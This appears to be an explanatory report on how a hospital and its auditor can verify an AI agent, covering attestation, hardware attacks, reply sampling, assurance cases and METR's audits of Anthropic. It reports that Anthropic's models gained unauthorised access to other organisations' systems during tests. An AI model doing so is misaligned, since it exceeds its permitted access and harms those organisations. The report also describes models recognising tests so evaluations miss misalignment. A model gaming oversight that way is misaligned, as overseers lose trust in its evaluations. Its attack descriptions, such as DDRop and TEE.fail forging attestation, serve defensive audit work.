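The hospital also has to know that the report comes from the machine that receives its letters. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert the connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected products including the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

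### How much it slows a model down

Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The loss shrank as the inputs grew longer and the chip processed more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200 and traced it to extra copying of data between protected and unprotected memory. Small jobs slow down the most because the copying takes up more of their total time.

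*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that protection reduced performance by only 1–3% on the B200, a still newer chip, when the software was well configured. With standard software the loss was 30–40%, which the paper attributes to avoidable settings. The tests compared runs with and without protection on the same machine, so differences between machines don't explain the result. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure.

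*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput between protected and unprotected runs. It also found that the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on, so a provider may need spare capacity for busy periods.

### What the hospital has to trust

A signed report is only as reliable as the manufacturer, the firmware, the signing keys and the physical security of the machine. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and the hospital could not tell.

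Attackers have broken the firmware and keys of some AMD processors using software alone. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious operator could read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret that one generation of AMD processors uses to derive its signing keys. An attacker with a chip's signing key can sign a report that lists any program they choose.

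Flaws in the processor matter even if the graphics chip is sound. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the protected virtual machine is a critical part of the trusted base because it has full control over the graphics chip's configuration.

Three physical attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, each use a device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. In TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and ran work on a graphics chip outside the protected region while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

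*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack, in which a device silently discards some of the data that the processor writes to memory. The processor later reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption hides the data but doesn't show whether it is up to date. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that designers left out a check for this so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers.

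DDRop lets an attacker's virtual machine on Intel TDX obtain a valid report containing a legitimate virtual machine's launch measurement. A provider could use this to serve a different model and still pass the hospital's check. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the server to install the device, whose parts cost $159.

The chip makers do not promise protection against such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* notes that a fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware, and that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack.

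Guards don't help much with claim B, because they work for the provider, which is the party that might substitute a model. If the provider rents machines from a separate cloud company, cheating would require that company's help or an intruder in its building. The hospital therefore needs evidence about who controls the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats this question as separate from both isolation and attestation, and describes a verifiable statement about custody that could accompany the chip's report.

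### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues argue for confidential computing mainly because an ordinary machine must decrypt a model's weights to use them. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of training that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. Confidential computing would also let an AI company run its model on a customer's own servers without handing over the weights. Many regulated organisations, such as hospitals, want assurance that the AI company's staff cannot read their data.

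According to the agenda, there is a large gap between demonstrations and production systems. For example, different chips lack a common attestation format, and operators need monitoring tools that don't expose what happens inside the protected region.

Gekker and colleagues doubt that today's trusted execution environments could withstand a well-resourced state. Even the best deployments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The agenda therefore proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation that uses them. The proposal ranked eighth in importance.

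The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would accept inputs and return outputs through a minimal interface, and its circuits would provide no path from the memory holding the weights to the outside. Because it would be much simpler than an ordinary graphics chip, engineers might be able to formally prove some of its security properties. It would also erase its secrets if it detected physical intrusion.

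Such a module could block attacks like DDRop, but nobody has built one for a large model. The agenda cites estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against state attackers, and projects that the complete module is several years from production. Its example of an acceptable target is a slowdown of less than 10%.

The outputs would still reveal something about the model, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate it. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detail, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but they consider the problem unsolved.

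### Checking a sample of replies

The hospital can also avoid relying on special hardware. An auditor with a copy of the evaluated weights could rerun some of the hospital's requests and compare the results with the provider's replies. If the provider substitutes another model's reply for a share *q* of requests, and the auditor checks *k* requests at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

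$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If the provider substituted 1% of its replies (*q*), 300 checks (*k*) would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one substitution. The rule of three applies here too, with substitutions in place of failures. If the provider substituted 10%, 29 checks would give the same chance.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of requests. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, rerunning ten of them at random gives 300 checks a month and adds only 1% to the computation.

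These odds hold only if the provider can't tell in advance which requests the auditor will check, so it should commit to every reply before the auditor chooses the sample. The auditor also needs the complete input and the random numbers behind each reply. For a closed model, the auditor may have to work on the provider's premises or inside a trusted execution environment. Rerunning real letters also means showing patient data to another party.

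Sampling is unlikely to catch a rare, targeted substitution. If a provider alters one reply in the month, the 300 checks have a 99% chance of missing it.

The comparison is complicated because two machines correctly running the same weights can round differently and so produce different text. If "tablet" and "capsule" have almost equal scores as the next word, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the two replies may then differ completely.

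The auditor can limit this problem by running the model on the provider's reply instead of generating a new one. At each position, the auditor checks whether the reply's token had the highest score or came very close. A near-tie then affects only one position, and the model can process the whole reply in a single pass.

The auditor still has to decide how much difference to allow. A strict limit produces false alarms, but with a loose one a slightly altered model may pass, such as a copy with coarser weights that uses less memory. For comparison, the most likely token under Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B would differ from the original's at about 41 positions in a 300-token reply.

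False alarms also make substitution harder to detect. If 1% of honest replies fail the comparison because of rounding, 300 checks of an honest provider will produce three failures on average. A provider that substitutes 1% of its replies will produce about six. An honest provider would have six or more failures about 8% of the time, so the auditor would need to run more checks or examine each failure more closely.

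### Comparing internal values

Two models may choose the same token even though their internal values differ. Anchuri and colleagues observed this difference in an image classifier and in the language model Llama-2-7B, and their random-path checks rely on it.

The team also presents a method in which two competing providers run the same request. As a simplified example, suppose each commits to a record of a million steps and they disagree about the final result. The checker compares their records at the halfway point. If the records match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the disagreement to one step, which the checker recomputes to find out which provider is wrong.

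At least one provider must be honest, and both must round in exactly the same way. If their rounding differs, the search may end at that harmless difference. Fixing the order of operations would prevent this but make the computation somewhat slower.

### How firm is the cryptography?

Signed reports, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on cryptography that attackers cannot break. In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind newer standards and, separately, in systems that people use every day.

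The newer standards are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST's ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding a grid point close to a given location. Both standards use grids with extra algebraic structure, which makes the calculations faster.

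On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. For instance, when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, a quasi-polynomial running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an exponential running time of 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

This comparison shows how the required computation grows, but not how much an attack on the standards would need. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding components, so they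 avoid the growth in *n* that favours the new algorithm. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

CIRG expects the attack to improve, but considers it an open question whether any improvement will matter in practice. Anthropic reported no improved attacks on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using those lattices. The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

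The other discoveries could matter sooner. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US officials announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. NIST called on other organisations to do the same, starting with critical systems.

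In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

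Neither company named the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use for encryption and signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves but accepted a larger curve and RSA, an older system, as temporary substitutes. Valsorda's inference from this advice is reasonable, but nobody has published an attack that would confirm it.

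### Signatures and old evidence

If Valsorda is right, attestation is vulnerable, because Intel's attestation reports have used signatures based on a 256-bit curve. An attacker who could break that curve could forge a report without touching the machine. Some compact zero-knowledge proofs use pairing-based cryptography, a related technique that is also on the NSA's list. Valsorda does not suspect hash functions, so commitments that rely only on hashing should remain binding.

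Evidence that has to last for years needs separate protection. Suppose the hospital archives an attestation report in 2026 and a court examines it in 2032. If anyone can forge the signature by then, the court cannot tell a genuine report from one forged the previous week. The hospital can prevent this by having an independent party timestamp the report in 2026 with a post-quantum signature, which would show that the report existed before forgery became practical. A single timestamp could cover many reports if it were applied to the root hash of a Merkle tree that contains them.

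A timestamp cannot protect the confidentiality of letters already sent over the network. Valsorda quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Medical records can stay sensitive for decades, so the hospital has reason to change its encryption first.

Adding a stronger signature is not enough while checkers still accept the old one, because an attacker can forge the old kind. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to replace algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. Replacing algorithms is harder for attestation than for a website, because some of the keys and signing methods are built into the chip. Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to its confidential-computing products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but a provider may keep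 its existing servers for years.

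## How can an outside auditor combine the evidence?

The evidence about the hospital's agent comes from several organisations and concerns different parts of the system. An auditor can combine it in an assurance case, a written argument that a system has a stated property. The auditor starts with a top claim and divides it into supporting claims until each is narrow enough for a proof, a test result or a record to support it directly. The auditor also states the assumptions behind each step. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its top claim is about safety.

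The auditor has to check how the top claim was divided into supporting claims, as well as the evidence for each one. If the supporting claims leave out a way for the system to fail, they can all be true while the top claim is false.

### A case for the hospital's agent

The top claim, Claim D, is that the agent will not cause serious harm. It needs conditions before anyone can assess it. Suppose the claim covers only drafting replies to referral letters, "serious harm" means injuring a patient or disclosing a record to an outsider, and attackers can send letters but cannot enter the data centre.

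| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent's process cannot send data outside the approved network | Machine-checked proof about the gateway and the program that carries out the agent's requests | All traffic passes through the verified code, and the hardware works |
| B: the provider serves the model that the evaluators tested | Attestation report, or a cryptographic proof for each reply | Nobody has tampered with the chip or forged its signature; for a cryptographic proof, the evaluators tested the integer model |
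| C: hostile text will not make the agent disclose records | 3,000 red-team attempts with no recorded disclosure | Real attacks resemble the tests, and the agent behaves the same in both |
| D: the agent will not cause serious harm | Claims A, B and C, plus an argument about ordinary mistakes | Clinicians notice dangerous drafts |

Claim C rules out every disclosure, but the 3,000 clean attempts only support an upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge recognises 60% of disclosures, that bound is 0.17%, and the auditor should include it in the claim. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

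Verified software can reduce how much of claim C depends on red-teaming. If the software limits the agent to one patient's record per letter, and the agent keeps no memory of earlier letters, the red-team result has to support only the claim about that record.

Even if claims A, B and C all hold and there is no attacker, the agent could still draft a letter with ten times the right dose. Requiring a clinician's approval helps only if clinicians read the drafts carefully. The hospital could measure this by adding wrong doses to practice drafts and counting how many the clinicians catch. It would also need to know how often the agent makes such mistakes in ordinary work. None of the three methods supplies these figures, so accepting claim D remains a matter of judgement.

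Suppose the auditor estimates a 1% chance that the argument for claim A fails, 2% for B, 10% for C and 10% for the part about clinicians. The chance that at least one fails is then between 10% (the largest estimate) and 23% (their sum), however the failures are related. Replacing attestation with a cryptographic proof that removed all doubt about claim B would lower the upper bound only to 21%. The hospital would gain more from better red-teaming or a second clinician.

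### When the evidence concerns different models

Suppose the red team tested the March version of the model, but the attestation report shows the provider serving an April update. Both documents are genuine, but the red-team result describes weights that the hospital does not use. The case no longer has direct evidence for claim C, so it cannot support claim D. Claim A still holds, because its proof covers any request that any model could make.

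The auditor can check whether the tested model is the deployed one by comparing the hash of the tested weights with the hash in the attested program. The agent's instructions, tools and sampling settings also affect its behaviour, so the attested program could check hashes of the files that define them too.

The verification method can also cause a mismatch. If the provider proves its replies with Sable, it serves an integer version of the model, so a red team that attacked the original would have to repeat its tests on that version.

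### How far each method reaches

An auditor choosing evidence for a case also has to know whether a method works at the size of the system in question.

| Method | Strongest claim supported | Largest system shown | Main assumption | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network verification | Every input in a stated set gets an acceptable output | Image classifier with 138 million weights | The deployed arithmetic matches the verifier's | Research tools with an annual competition |
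| Probability bounds for a language model (BEAVER) | For one prompt, the chance of a violation lies between two limits | 70 billion parameters, replies of up to 32 tokens | The oracle recognises violations | Research prototype |
| Proof using a world model | Outcomes stay within stated limits | No large demonstration | The model of the world is right | Largely untested |
| Software verification | The code meets its specification whatever the AI model requests | A complete kernel; core parts of a commercial hypervisor | The hardware works and all actions pass through the code | In commercial use for some components |
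| Automated red-teaming | A confirmed failure, or a limit on the failure rate for similar attempts | Leading commercial models | Future attempts resemble the tests | In regular use |
| Cryptographic proof | A reply came from the committed weights | 32 billion parameters for a whole reply, 401 billion for one token | The cryptography is secure | Prototypes, 41 to 95 times slower than the model |
| Attestation | A chip loaded the stated program and weights | Commercial language-model services | Nobody has broken the chip or its keys | Commercial products, with known physical attacks |
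| Rechecking a sample of replies | Substitutions are probably rarer than a stated share | 7 billion parameters for checks of internal values | The provider cannot predict the sample | Simple in principle, but rounding complicates it |

For a large language model, the hospital could use attestation, red-teaming and verified access rules now. Cryptographic proofs would have to become much faster before the hospital could use them to check every reply from a secret model.

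### METR's review of Anthropic

Some AI companies already write arguments that resemble assurance cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue about the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern harm from known misalignment, unknown misalignment, and the company's ability to prevent catastrophic harm if a model is misaligned.

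Claim 3 is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Two of these four arguments support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The four together can support a stronger conclusion, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if each of two tests misses a misaligned model one time in five, both will miss it one time in 25 if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they always fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists one such common cause among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

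METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Evidence about the limits of the models' capabilities persuaded them more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training did. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

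A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited capabilities weakens with each stronger model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

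An auditor can also reject an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its main concern was that the model might notice when it was being tested. Red-team results have the same weakness, because a model might also notice that it is being red-teamed.

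### What companies have promised and what the EU requires

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

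By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The list includes no deadline for the auditors' findings and no description of the evidence they should examine. Companies could also hire auditors a month before the standards exist.

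Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. Anthropic's numbered claims give an auditor something definite to examine, but another company could choose different claims and thresholds. Gekker and colleagues ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance in their agenda.

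This objection is strongest against claims like D. An auditor can already check a proof about a gateway or compare two hashes without relying on an unsettled theory of how models form goals.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It does not require formal or cryptographic proof. A voluntary code of practice for these providers adds evaluation by qualified outsiders, with some exceptions.

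### What an auditor can see

An auditor needs the weights to calculate their hash, rerun the provider's replies independently or use Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare failures. The auditor also needs the logs to tell whether the provider has reported every failure.

Access has varied widely even between METR's projects. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also use the model, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, its access included internal models and their unedited reasoning. Anthropic has since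 begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Outside review can expose gaps that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but its search had missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as severe. An auditor who received only the original 141,000 transcripts would not have seen the fourth incident.

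Even with good access, an auditor may be unable to publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must rely on METR's judgement about material they cannot examine.

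That is not enough to assure the public. Cotra argues that the evidence itself should be open, because a field cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Anthropic replies that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets.

Cryptography could narrow this disagreement for some evidence. For example, a company can prove a test score without revealing the model's weights. But that proof would not help readers decide whether staff had correctly interpreted an ambiguous monitoring record.

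### Who the auditor depends on

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid findings that could cost it the contract. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR was not paid for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, but Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For the October misalignment review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

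In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

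METR's criticism of the February and August reports is evidence that these ties have not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings, but the objection about authority remains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors get their powers from law, whereas METR depends on the company for access even when it takes no money.

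### Passing the evidence on

For the hospital's case, the auditor needs documents from the software supplier, the evaluators, the provider and the chip's manufacturer. A formal proof is relatively easy to share because the auditor can run an independent checker on it. The auditor also needs the specification, the source code and a way to confirm that the program in use was built from that code. To check an attestation report, the auditor needs current reference values from the manufacturer. Red-team results are harder to share because a full record contains working attacks. If the hospital receives only a summary, it has to rely on the auditor to check the judge's decisions.

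Giving an auditor more evidence also creates another target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

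### Updates after the audit

On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues published their assessment of the risk as it stood in July. Anthropic had already published METR's summary for a newer model in September, and the October assessment did not automatically cover that model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Dykstra argues that people responsible for a system they only partly understand must update their evidence as the system changes. The proposed measures include invalidation latency, roughly the time it takes to withdraw a conclusion after one of its assumptions fails. An annual audit could leave the hospital relying on an outdated conclusion for months.

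Attestation can shorten that delay. The hospital's software could compare each new report with the value the auditor approved, and stop sending letters if the two differ. An update to the weights would change the value, so the provider would have to keep the old version running until the evaluators had tested the new one. An urgent security fix would also change it. The hospital would then have to choose between an audited version with a known flaw, an unaudited version without that flaw, and no agent.
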